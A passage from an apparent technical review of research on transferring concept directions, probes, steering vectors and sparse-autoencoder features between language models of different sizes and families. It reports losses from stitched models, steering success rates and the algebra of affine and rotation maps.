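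The team also zeroed the outputs of universal neurons while the model was running. This changed the predictions far more than zeroing the other neurons did, and the first layer was by far the most sensitive. Nandan and colleagues take this as strong evidence that universal neurons are core components of what GPT-2 has learned. The first-layer result is plausible, since Lad and colleagues also found that layer essential to GPT-2. The comparison with the other neurons is harder to accept. According to the paper, zeroing all of them had a minimal effect, although they make up about 94% of the total. That would mean GPT-2 barely needs most of its feed-forward blocks. It would help to know exactly how many neurons the control removed.

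Matching individual neurons is a much stricter test than matching directions, so two GPT-2s can share more than a twentieth of what they represent despite these low percentages. One replica could represent sentiment with a single neuron while another spread it over a hundred neurons that each do other things as well. No neuron would match, yet the mean difference would give a sentiment direction in both. Gurnee and colleagues also compared only replicas of the same size, not GPT-2 small with GPT-2 Medium.

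### SVCCA across the four sizes

Roeder and colleagues compared models of different sizes by running about 2,000 sentences through all four of OpenAI's GPT-2 models and recording the activations at the last layer and three earlier ones. They then applied SVCCA to each of the six pairs of models, keeping a fixed number of directions (16, 64, 256 or 768) rather than enough to account for 99% of the variance. The largest number, 768, is the full width of GPT-2 small but three quarters of the width of GPT-2 Medium.

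The last layers were much more alike than the earlier ones, as Roeder and colleagues had expected from their identifiability theorem. This result is of little help with concept directions, which usually come from a model's middle layers. The team also averaged over the six pairs of models, so the result includes no separate figure for GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium.

### The two maps between GPT-2 and Medium

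Chen and colleagues studied this pair in the most detail. They used the residual stream after six layers of GPT-2, $h_A$, and after ten layers of Medium, $h_B$, because their SVCCA search had found the best match there. They fitted an affine map in each direction, $T_\uparrow$ from GPT-2 to Medium and $T_\downarrow$ from Medium to GPT-2.

Together the maps contain about 1.6 million numbers, compared with 479 million parameters in the two models. The training data were the activations of both models on 180,000 passages of OpenWebText, each up to 512 tokens long, with no labels of any kind. For each token, training minimised

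$$\|T_\uparrow(h_A) - h_B\|^2 + \|T_\downarrow(h_B) - h_A\|^2 + \alpha\,\|T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)) - h_A\|^2 + \alpha\,\|T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)) - h_B\|^2$$

with each squared error averaged over the coordinates. The last two terms, for the round trips, are the inversion penalty.

Without the penalty, the maps would shrink the activations. Suppose each model had a single coordinate with variance 1, and the two coordinates had a correlation of 0.9. The best prediction in either direction would be 0.9 times the input, because least squares shrinks predictions when the input only partly determines the output. A round trip, from one model to the other and back, would reduce every activation to 0.81 of its value. With $\alpha = 1$, the best factor is about 0.98, and a round trip preserves 0.96 of the value. The squared error of the one-way predictions rises only from 0.190 to 0.196.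 Chen and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and chose 1 for all their experiments.

Training the maps instead to make the combined model predict the next token well would have taken more compute, and matching the activations turned out to be enough. Matching also makes the result easier to interpret, because a map trained on predictions could learn to supply whatever the second model needs, whether or not the first model represents it in a similar way.

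### What the losses mean

To test the maps, Chen and colleagues stitched the models together. They ran one model up to the chosen layer, mapped its activations into the other model, and let that model finish. They then measured the cross-entropy loss on new OpenWebText passages, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the stitched model assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 3.07 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among $e^{3.07} \approx 21.5$ equally likely tokens.

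| Computation | Layers that run | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | All 12 of GPT-2 | 3.07 | 21.5 |
| Medium alone | All 24 of Medium | 2.77 | 16.0 |
| Stitched upward | First 6 of GPT-2, last 14 of Medium | 3.08 | 21.8 |
| Stitched downward | First 10 of Medium, last 6 of GPT-2 | 3.35 | 28.5 |
| GPT-2, mapped to Medium's space and back | All 12 of GPT-2 | 3.07 | 21.5 |
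| Medium, mapped to GPT-2's space and back | All 24 of Medium | 2.81 | 16.6 |

The upward stitch is the most striking result. Medium's last 14 layers learned to work with the output of Medium's own first ten, yet after a single affine map they can use GPT-2's activations nearly as well as GPT-2's own last six layers do. They do no better than those six, despite being larger and more numerous. Either Medium's first ten layers compute something that GPT-2's first six do not, or GPT-2 computes it too but stores it in a form that an affine map can't translate. Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a difference in how the two models use their spaces, which is compatible with both explanations.

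Mapping Medium's activations to GPT-2's space and back passes them through 768 numbers and raises the loss by only 0.04. So 768 numbers can hold nearly everything Medium's later layers use, and the number of coordinates is probably not the main obstacle.

GPT-2 may not represent all of it, however. Training rewards the two maps for undoing each other, so the downward map can place information in directions that GPT-2 hardly uses, and the upward map can recover it from there. The downward stitch suggests that something like this happens. GPT-2's last six layers receive the same 768 numbers, mapped down from the output of GPT-2 Medium's first ten layers, and predict worse from them than from GPT-2's own activations, with a loss of 3.35 instead of 3.07.

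Chen and colleagues report the increase in loss relative to the model that finishes the computation. This increase is similar in both directions, at 11% for stitching upward and 9.1% for stitching downward. Relative to the model that starts the computation, stitching upward adds only 0.01 to GPT-2's loss, but stitching downward adds 0.58 to GPT-2 Medium's.

The GPT-2 pair is also the most favourable of the three the team tested, and the only one in which the larger model could take over from the smaller one with almost no increase in loss. In the Pythia pair, the upward stitch had a loss of 3.99, well above the smaller model's 3.60. In the Gemma pair, the stitch had a loss of 3.28, against 2.52 for the smaller model, although the team stitched those models at a later relative depth.

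Stitching two replicas of GPT-2 Medium together would help to interpret these numbers. If the stitched model also had a loss well above 2.77, part of the gap would come from separate training rather than the difference in size. The replicas that Gurnee and colleagues used would be suitable, but nobody seems to have published this comparison for them.

The average loss can also be low even when the map fails to preserve a particular concept. If sentiment affects one token in a thousand and the map removes it, raising the loss on those tokens by 1, the average rises by only 0.001. Finding out which concepts the map preserves requires looking at individual features.

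### Structural and semantic features

Chen and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on GPT-2 and transferred its features to GPT-2 Medium. Transferring a feature requires both maps, one for its detection direction and one for its reconstruction direction. They then asked whether features that respond to sentence structure transfer better than features that respond to meaning. Separately, they used the same maps to transfer whole SAEs to save training time.

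The features were sorted into structural and semantic ones using sentences from a large corpus. Another language model, Gemma-2-9b-it, was prompted to rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the punctuation, grammar and function words such as "the" and "and" but replacing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with unrelated ones. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" could become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature counted as structural if it was active somewhere in the original sentence and in all five rewrites, and as semantic otherwise. A feature for the last comma in a list would therefore be structural, and a feature for fruit would be semantic.

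The sorting takes little effort and is somewhat noisy. A feature for the word "But" counts as structural because the rewriting leaves "But" in place. In the Pythia examples, a feature for words ending in "-bility" counts as semantic, although it seems to respond more to a word's form than to its meaning.

The team scored each transfer by what the feature contributes to the correct prediction. For feature $i$ at token $t$, this contribution is

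$$a_i(t) = f_i(t)\,\bigl(g(y_{t+1}) \cdot d_i\bigr)$$

where $f_i(t)$ is the strength of the feature, $d_i$ is its reconstruction direction, and $g(y_{t+1})$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for the token that actually comes next. They calculated this for the original feature in GPT-2 and the carried feature in Medium, and correlated the two over many tokens. A high correlation means that the feature is active in the same places and favours the same next tokens in both models. The score is only an approximation, because it applies the unembedding matrix to the direction immediately and ignores what Medium's remaining 14 layers do with it.

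Structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features were more polarised and made up most of both the best and the worst scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that both models represent the basic structure of language in a similar space, and that the larger one uses its additional dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings. If so, some of the low-scoring features would be ones whose concepts GPT-2 Medium represents in more detail.

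The pattern may simply reflect how often features are active, as the team partly acknowledges. Structural features tend to be active more often, so they account for more of the variance in the activations, and a map that minimises squared error tends to preserve them better. The sorting makes this problem worse, because it partly measures how common a feature is. If a feature is active in 90% of all sentences regardless of their content, it has about an even chance of being active in all six versions. For a feature active in 10% of sentences, the chance is one in a million. Comparing structural and semantic features that are equally common would separate the two explanations. The Pythia and Gemma pairs showed a similar pattern.

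### Features that control confidence and attention

Gurnee and colleagues found "entropy neurons" in both GPT-2 sizes, which control how confident the model is rather than favouring certain words. Just before the unembedding matrix, a normalisation step rescales the final vector to a standard length. An entropy neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to almost nothing. This hardly affects the logits directly, but it lengthens the final vector, so the normalisation step shrinks the vector's other components.

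For example, suppose that the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3, and that the logits of two candidate tokens differ by 2 after normalisation. The odds between them are then $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. If an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular component of length 4, the total length rises from 3 to 5. After normalisation, the relevant part is 3/5 as long as before, so the difference in logits falls to 1.2 and the odds fall to about 3.3 to 1. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the model becomes less certain. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed such a neuron at higher values in GPT-2 Medium, the entropy of the predictions generally rose, with some exceptions.

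Chen and colleagues found two SAE features in GPT-2 that were large and lay mostly in directions that barely affect the unembedding matrix's output. The team defined these as the weakest 2% of directions, which is only about 15 in GPT-2 and 20 in Medium. Both features kept these properties after the transfer, even though the maps had no access to either model's unembedding matrix. The team concluded that the features keep their role. That is likely, but the evidence comes only from the features' size and direction. Amplifying them in Medium and measuring the entropy would test this directly.

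The third feature, the attention-deactivation neuron, can almost switch off an attention head by raising the weight the head puts on the first token of the text. A head's weights always add up to 1, so this leaves less weight for the other tokens. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which marks the beginning and has no content. Gurnee and colleagues found that in a typical head of GPT-2 Medium, this token contributes a vector about 19 times smaller than other tokens do, so a head that gives it 90% of the weight adds very little to the residual stream.

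To look for features that switch attention heads off, Chen and colleagues first scored each combination of a feature and a later head. They then removed the feature's contribution to the head's input at the current token, left everything else unchanged, and measured the head's attention to the first token. In GPT-2, they found one feature whose removal lowered this attention, so the feature normally helps switch the head off. After the transfer to GPT-2 Medium, they found a head on which the feature had the same effect.

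In GPT-2 Medium, the same feature also had the opposite effect on another head. Removing it raised that head's attention to the first token, so the feature helps to switch the head on. Chen and colleagues call this somewhat mysterious and do not explain it.

This may not be so strange, because each head reads the residual stream through its own matrices, so one direction can affect different heads differently. Medium also has 224 heads after the point of the stitch, while GPT-2 has 72. Finding one that responds each way among that many heads wouldn't be surprising. But this also weakens the evidence that the feature kept its role, because a direction with no special role might give the same result. Ruling that out would require repeating the search with random directions and checking whether the original feature also switches on some heads in GPT-2.

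### Levels of sharing reached by the pair

GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium contain much of the same information, and a map trained without labels can carry at least some directions from one to the other. The evidence comes from probes as well as the stitch. Chen and colleagues chose the SAE features that best distinguished two classes of text in GPT-2 and trained a classifier on them. They then mapped Medium's activations into GPT-2's space and applied the classifier there. Across eight datasets, these classifiers generally did better than ones based on random features. They did poorly on the datasets of programming languages and human languages, but retraining them on the same features of the mapped activations fixed this. So Medium also contains the information needed for these datasets, and the features still detect it, but the classifiers trained on GPT-2 don't fit Medium's mapped activations.

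It is less clear whether the two models also have the same geometry. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared the token embeddings of all four GPT-2 models. They calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of 20,000 tokens in each model and found that these similarities correlated strongly across sizes, so tokens that are close together in one model tend to be close together in the others. But embeddings are only the start of the computation, and the representations in the middle layers could be arranged differently.

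A Procrustes map between the middle layers of GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium would be a good test of whether they share the same geometry, because it preserves lengths and angles. There doesn't seem to be a published result for this pair. For Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2, which are less similar, *Linear operators between language model families* reports that a rotation explained 22% of the variance and an unrestricted linear map explained 46%, so the geometry of those two models differs.

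Some evidence suggests that steering transfers within the GPT-2 family, though Chen and colleagues tested steering only on Gemma. Lee, Weber and colleagues fitted a linear map between the token vectors of two models and used it to transfer toxicity directions between GPT-2 sizes. They tested the transferred directions by subtracting them from the target model's activations on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. In *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023), a similar map was used to transfer a steering matrix from GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, where the matrix did about as well as the best competing method. Neither experiment mapped between middle layers, and the second transferred a whole matrix rather than a direction.

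An earlier forum proposal would be a better test of shared concepts. *Toy Problem*, a forum post on AI alignment, asks how a model could pass on its concept of a detective story to a successor, as a simpler substitute for human values. One suggestion was to find a "detective story" vector in GPT-2 small, learn a linear map from its layer 3 to layer 12 of GPT-2 XL, and use the mapped vector to steer XL. Both layers are a quarter of the way through their models. Neither the vector nor the map would be optimised on XL's output, so if XL then wrote detective stories, the best explanation would be that the two models have corresponding directions. The person who proposed the experiment doubted that GPT-2 small was capable enough for it to work.

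No one seems to have published an experiment that maps the mean difference for sentiment from a middle layer of GPT-2 to one of GPT-2 Medium and compares its effect with that of Medium's own mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker made such a comparison in newer models, testing probes and steering vectors separately. For now, the claim that a mapped direction has the same effect in GPT-2 Medium rests mainly on results for toxicity.

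There is one direct comparison at the last level, which requires both models to perform the same computation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others stop the model from attending to that name, and a third group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found all of these components in GPT-2 Medium too.

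GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium do this task in broadly the same way, but one part differs. Both models have heads that lower the probability of names in the sentence. In GPT-2 small, these heads attend to all the names, which may hedge the prediction. In GPT-2 Medium, they attend only to the second "John" and lower the probability of that name alone, which probably helps the model predict better.

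## Do carried directions still work?

If a direction taken from one model still works after a researcher maps it into another, that is evidence that the two models share it. The evidence is weaker if the map was fitted on texts about the concept, because the map can pick up the target model's own direction from those texts. A change in the model's output is also weak evidence by itself, because a large enough push in almost any direction changes what a model writes. The most informative tests fit the map on ordinary text and compare the carried direction with the target model's own direction and with random ones. Few published tests do all of this.

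### From Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B

Bello and colleagues fitted an affine map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens of The Pile, a large collection of general text. They used it to carry over directions for mentioning dogs, writing in French and writing in capitals. In their published example, the prompt didn't mention dogs, but the steered 9B model continued it with talk of a dog-catcher and a puppy's first obedience trial. A vector for refusing requests had a similar effect whichever of the two models it came from, judging by 15 responses at each steering strength.

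Their larger test used multiple-choice questions with two answers. The score for each question is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other, and steering is supposed to raise it. On most tasks, the 9B's scores under the carried vector correlated strongly with its scores under its own vector, and the squared differences were small. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if neither vector had any effect, both sets of scores would equal the unsteered ones and the correlation would be 1. Comparing how much each vector changed the scores would have avoided this problem.

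The team also added the map's constant offset to each carried vector, although the offset cancels when mapping the difference between two points. Every carried vector therefore contained the same extra component. How much this matters depends on the size of the offset.

Chen and colleagues used the same two models and a concept that is easier to score, the language of the reply. For 20 European languages, they took translated sentences from the European Parliament and computed the mean difference between tokens of that language and English tokens. They then gave the models 163 English prompts, none of which asked for another language. While the model wrote, they held the component of its activations along the vector at its average value for the chosen language. The table gives the share of replies in that language for six of the 20:

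| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |

Without steering, almost no replies were in any of these languages. Each model has its own Greek direction that works very well, but the map from the 2B to the 9B doesn't carry one to the other. As in the earlier example of a Danish direction, the cause may be that the map was fitted on overwhelmingly English text, here OpenWebText. Refitting it with some Greek text added would show whether that is the cause.

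The French result is odd because the 9B model's own vector almost failed while the carried one worked. The same happened in Italian, Portuguese and Dutch. It is hard to see why a direction from a smaller model would work so much better than a native one, so the native vectors for these languages may have had another problem, such as an unsuitable strength. Chen and colleagues score each language by dividing the carried vector's success by the native vector's and capping the result at 1. French therefore counts as perfect transfer, although its score mostly reflects the native vector's failure.

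The steering strength also depended on labels, because the team recalculated the average value for each language in the target model using text in that language. Only the direction was mapped to the target model without labels.

### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) reports the largest jump in size so far, in models that reason in writing before they answer. These models often recheck steps that were already right. Vitenko looked for a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that makes the model carry on instead of starting another check.

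Vitenko found the direction using two networks. The first describes an activation in words, and the second rebuilds an activation from the description. Vitenko took 35 points in a single solution where the model was about to express doubt. Each description included a prediction of what would come next, usually a doubt or a check, and Vitenko replaced it with an ordinary next step. The second network then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions. The direction is the average difference between these activations after each was scaled to length one.

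Ridge regression supplied the maps to three larger Qwen3 models, at layers about 70% of the way through each. In the names of the two largest, "A3B" and "A22B" mean that only 3 and 22 billion parameters are active for any one token. Vitenko added the carried direction at paragraph breaks while the models solved 400 problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems, four times each:

| Model | Tokens saved, carried direction | Tokens saved, random direction through the same map | Change in accuracy | Change in accuracy on harder problems |
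|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 30.2% | not applicable | −2.1 points | −7.0 points |
| 8B | 31.9% | −6.6% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B-A3B | 30.2% | −7.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B-A22B | 35.1% | −3.5% (development questions) | −0.8 | −5.6 |

Random directions made the solutions longer, so the savings must come from something in the direction itself that all four models use, rather than from the map or from disturbing the model in general. The nearly equal savings are less remarkable, because Vitenko tuned the strength separately for each model. Among the strengths that kept accuracy within a set limit on development questions, Vitenko chose the one whose saving was closest to the 1.7B model's. The pushes were large, between 0.75 and 1.5 times the length of the activation.

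Building the same direction in the larger models themselves would have required training new description networks, which nobody did. The nearest comparison uses a simpler direction, the mean difference between activations before an ordinary paragraph and activations before one that begins with "Wait". This direction saved 26.7% of tokens when built in the 8B model itself and 22.0%, about four fifths as much, when carried over from the 1.7B model.

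The last column of the table covers 128 problems from harder competitions. Accuracy on these problems fell at every model size, perhaps because more of the checks are necessary. If so, the direction kept both its benefit and its drawback when Vitenko carried it to larger models.

### When the map has already seen the concept

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that carried vectors steer about as well as native ones, even between model families. They tested eleven concepts, including happiness, fairness and sycophancy, on chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. But in their main experiment they fitted each map on the same texts that defined the concept, which nearly guarantees success.

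The reason is simple algebra. Let the rows of $X_A$ and $X_B$ be the two models' activations on the concept's $n$ texts. The mean difference in model A is a weighted sum of its rows, $v_A = X_A^\top c$, where $c$ contains $1/|P|$ for each positive text and $-1/|N|$ for each negative one. Model B's is $v_B = X_B^\top c$, with the same weights. If there are fewer texts than coordinates, and the activations are linearly independent, least squares can fit every text perfectly, so $M X_A^\top = X_B^\top$. Then

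$$M v_A = M X_A^\top c = X_B^\top c = v_B$$

The carried vector is exactly the target's own. This would be true even if model B's activations were random numbers.

The largest concept dataset has 1,000 entries, or at most 2,000 texts if each entry is a pair, which is fewer than the 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates in these models. The results are consistent with the algebra. For seven concepts, Huang and colleagues used the mean difference and measured the probability of the matching answer. The carried vector's score was within about 2 percentage points of the native vector's in all 42 cases. For the other four concepts, including happiness, they used the main axis of variation among the differences. The carried vector then doesn't match the native one exactly, but for happiness, for example, it is still a combination of the target model's own happy-minus-sad differences.

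Their second experiment is a real test. Here they fitted the map on texts about a different concept. The table shows how happy the models' responses were, on a scale from 0 to 10, as rated by GPT-4o mini:

| Target model | No steering | Own vector | Source of the carried vector | Map fitted on happiness | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 5.56 | 8.52 | Qwen2 | 9.16 | 6.34 |
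| Llama 2 | 5.56 | 8.52 | Llama 3.1 | 8.92 | 5.72 |
| Qwen2 | 3.82 | 7.04 | Llama 2 | 7.32 | 3.88 |
| Qwen2 | 3.82 | 7.04 | Llama 3.1 | 7.66 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.51 | 8.74 | Llama 2 | 9.34 | 6.68 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.51 | 8.74 | Qwen2 | 7.72 | 7.72 |

Two of the six vectors kept most of their effect with the unrelated map, and two kept almost none. Huang and colleagues set the strength by hand for each case, using values between 0.5 and 4 for the last column, so some of the variation may come from the strength rather than the direction.

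Huang and colleagues count 17 failures in 216 cases for unrelated maps across all eleven concepts. But their table contains only 108 such scores, and 22 of them are worse than no steering. For the seven concepts also scored on free-form answers, 16 of 42 scores were worse than no steering, although some of these concepts didn't respond to the target model's own vector either. Huang and colleagues conclude that one linear map serves many concepts. The results support a weaker claim, that a map fitted on one concept often helps with another. These maps may also understate how well directions can carry over, because a few hundred texts on a single subject are a poor basis for a map between whole models.

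The team also carried vectors from Qwen2-0.5B to larger models, where stronger pushes had larger effects. But they again fitted the maps on the concept's own texts, so these results provide little evidence about whether small and large models share directions.

### Probes and steering vectors across families

Sadeghi and Becker made the most careful comparison. They fitted their maps without using the concept being tested, moved both probes and steering vectors between the same models, and compared each with the target model's own probe or steering vector. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and tested two concepts: sentiment in Yelp reviews and truthfulness in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

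Comparing two steering vectors fairly is difficult because either one will do more if the researcher pushes harder. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared them at a fixed side effect. They steered the model on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences and measured how much its predictions for the next token changed:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot \mid x),\; p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

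Here $N$ is the set of neutral sentences, and $p_0$ is the model's prediction without steering. They chose a small value of $K$ for each target model and read off every vector's effect at the strength that produced this value. When the strength is small, $K$ grows with its square, while the effect on the concept grows roughly in proportion to it. Suppose one vector shifts sentiment by 2 with $K = 0.004$, and another shifts it by 1 with $K = 0.001$. Halving the first vector's strength reduces its $K$ to 0.001 and its effect to 1, so the two vectors are equally good.

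The budgets for sentiment were between 0.0016 and 0.0028. After "Overall, the experience was", a model's own mean difference at these budgets multiplied the odds of a positive word over a negative one by 1.8 to 2.3. A limitation of the budget is that two vectors that disturb neutral sentences equally may still disturb the task by different amounts.

The next table shows how much of the target's own performance each carried direction kept. For probes, this is the share of above-chance performance, measured by how often a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one:

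| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81 to 91% of their performance, and mean differences kept 44 to 93% of their effect. Probes did better in every case except sentiment carried from Llama to Qwen.

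Even so, Sadeghi and Becker classify nine of the twelve cases as inconclusive. Before the experiment, they had decided to call a direction strongly shared if it kept at least 80% and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. All the probes passed the upper threshold, but nine of the steering vectors fell between the two thresholds. "Inconclusive" therefore means that the steering vector kept a middling share of its effect, not that the measurements were too noisy to use. Of the other three cases, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma counts as shared for probes but not for steering, and the two sentiment vectors carried into Qwen count as shared for both.

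Part of the gap between probes and steering comes from how probes are scored. The target's own probes ranked 96 to 98% of pairs correctly, and near this ceiling a probe can become much worse at separating the classes while its score hardly falls. For example, a probe that drops from 97% to 90% keeps 85% of its above-chance performance, but if both classes follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between them along the probe has shrunk by about a third. Measured by this distance, the carried probes kept only 65 to 79% of the separation achieved by the target's own probes. They still did better than steering in all six truthfulness cases, but in only three of the six sentiment cases.

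The gap between carried probes and carried vectors was clearer for a third concept, whether the model would fail to find the answer to a factual question. The probes kept 82 to 92% of the distance between the classes, but on questions where the model had been guessing, the vectors produced only 30 to 79% of the increase in replies such as "I don't know" that the target's own vectors produced.

The maps may cause some of the loss in steering effect. They predicted the target's activations worse on texts about truthfulness (13 to 26% of the variance) than on reviews (23 to 47%), and truthfulness vectors also lost more of their effect. But when model pairs are compared on truthfulness, the maps into Gemma fitted best and the vectors carried into Gemma worked worst, so overall fit is a crude guide to how well any one direction transfers. Refitting the maps on text that includes reviews and factual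 claims, without their labels, would show how much of the loss is avoidable.

The choice of direction also matters. Instead of the mean difference, Sadeghi and Becker carried a direction partway between the mean difference and the best probe. For sentiment, this worked better in all six cases, with 79 to 120% of the effect of the target's own mean difference. The target's own in-between direction was also stronger than its mean difference, and the carried direction had 63 to 85% of that stronger effect. For truthfulness, the change helped in some cases and hurt in others.

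The twelve cases come from three models, so they are not twelve independent tests. For example, a peculiarity of Gemma would affect eight of them.

### How simple can the map be?

We can learn more about the two models from a successful transfer when the map is simpler. Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team trained it on the same data from which they derived their steering vectors, and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. Bello and colleagues had more success with affine maps fitted on general text. The different training text could explain the disagreement, so these results don't establish that concept directions need a nonlinear map.

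A nonlinear map also changes the question. If $F$ is the map, adding $\delta$ to the source's activation moves the mapped activation by

$$F(h + \delta) - F(h)$$

This vector is the same for every $h$ if the map is affine, but depends on $h$ if the map is nonlinear, so a single direction in the source model can become many directions in the target. Successful steering with a nonlinear map therefore shows that the map can translate one model's activations into the other's, but not that the two models share a direction.

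At the other extreme is the Procrustes map, which can only rotate. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether rotations are enough for steering. They worked with directions for individual words. At a chosen layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation affects the final vectors at that token and later ones, and averaged this over many texts to get a matrix of derivatives $J$. With $g(y)$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to word $y$, the word's direction is

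$$v_y = J^\top g(y)$$

To a first approximation, this is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word.

Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between pairs of language models using the directions of 6,000 words, then tested it on 300 others. No test word shared a stem with a word used for fitting, so fitting on "dogs" could not help with "dog". The models in each pair came from different families but were similar in size, with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters. Steering with the rotated directions was 92% as effective as steering with directions carried by an unrestricted linear map. This percentage does not measure how well either map does against the target model's own directions. The unrestricted map may have been at a disadvantage, since 6,000 words are not many for fitting a matrix with thousands of rows and columns.

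A rotation between such large spaces is very flexible, so the study included a control that paired each word in one model with the wrong word in the other before fitting. A rotation fitted this way has the same freedom but no true word correspondence to fit. The study also shuffled word labels to check the similarity of the two sets of directions. In late layers, their CKA averaged 0.78 between families with the correct labels and 0.002 with shuffled ones. The unembedding vectors alone reached 0.64, so much of the agreement was already present in how the models score words at the output.

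The result may not hold for a concept like sentiment, because word directions are defined by their effect on the output, and the middle layers may arrange more abstract concepts differently. Sadeghi and Becker's rotations moved probes for sentiment and truthfulness about as well as affine maps in most cases. For sentiment probes moved into Gemma, though, the rotations kept only 57% and 76% of the target's performance, while affine maps kept 86% and 91%. Nobody steered with these rotations, so it is still unclear whether a rotation is enough to carry a sentiment vector.

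Rotated word directions also worked in models that process images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL-2B, which can answer questions about pictures. When they added the rotated direction to a photograph of a dog, the model identified the animal as an elephant. Similar transfers worked with image classifiers trained without any text, so shared training text can't fully explain why directions transfer.

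### Which directions transfer best

Of the conditions that seem to favour transfer, using a direction for reading rather than steering has the best support, because Sadeghi and Becker tested both in the same models. It also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a probe trained on Pythia-70m and applied to mapped activations from Pythia-160m was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model itself. But reading's advantage may be limited to concepts chosen in advance. Vitenko also used the 1.7B model's description network to read activations from the 8B and 30B models. The descriptions mostly reflected the text the models had just processed, and contained only a faint signal of whether the larger model was more likely than the small one to start doubting, with rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19.

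Frequent concepts also seem to transfer better, as the results for languages suggest. Chen and colleagues got weaker results when they carried vectors for following formatting instructions between the chat versions of the two Gemma models. They suspect the cause is the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, which were absent from the text used to fit the map. Some instructions also had only about ten examples, which makes a vector noisy in any model. Transfer may depend on how often a concept appears in the text used to fit the map, rather than on how well the models represent it. If so, changing that text could improve transfer, and would be much easier than retraining a model.

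The evidence for staying within one model family is mixed. Models with the same tokenizer are easier to map, and Vitenko's direction still worked when carried from one Qwen3 model to a far larger one. But a sentiment vector kept 93% of its effect when carried from Llama to Qwen, while a Greek vector lost nearly all of its effect between two Gemma models. These experiments used different concepts, maps and measures, and none carried the same direction both within a family and between families. Sentiment should be one of the easier concepts to carry between GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, since the models share a tokenizer and opinions are common in web text.

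## Sharing whole sets of features

Transferring directions between models one at a time only tests concepts that someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of features without anyone choosing them in advance. Researchers have compared these sets of features between models by transferring an SAE from one model to another, matching the features of separately trained SAEs, and training a single SAE for several models.

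### Carrying an SAE into a larger model

Suppose someone has an SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 and wants one for layer 10 of GPT-2 Medium. Chen and colleagues noticed that their two affine maps already provide it. Take an activation $h_B$ from Medium, map it down into GPT-2's space, run GPT-2's SAE on it, and map the reconstruction back up. With $M$ and $b$ for the upward map and $M_{\text{rev}}$ and $b_{\text{rev}}$ for the downward one, the feature strengths are

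$$f = \sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(M_{\text{rev}} h_B + b_{\text{rev}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr) = \sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}} M_{\text{rev}}\, h_B + W_{\text{enc}} b_{\text{rev}} + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr)$$

and the reconstruction is

$$\hat h_B = M(W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}) + b = M W_{\text{dec}}\, f + M b_{\text{dec}} + b$$

Both lines have the form of an ordinary SAE, so the maps disappear into its weights:

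$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}} M_{\text{rev}}, \quad b'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}} b_{\text{rev}} + b_{\text{enc}}, \quad W'_{\text{dec}} = M W_{\text{dec}}, \quad b'_{\text{dec}} = M b_{\text{dec}} + b$$

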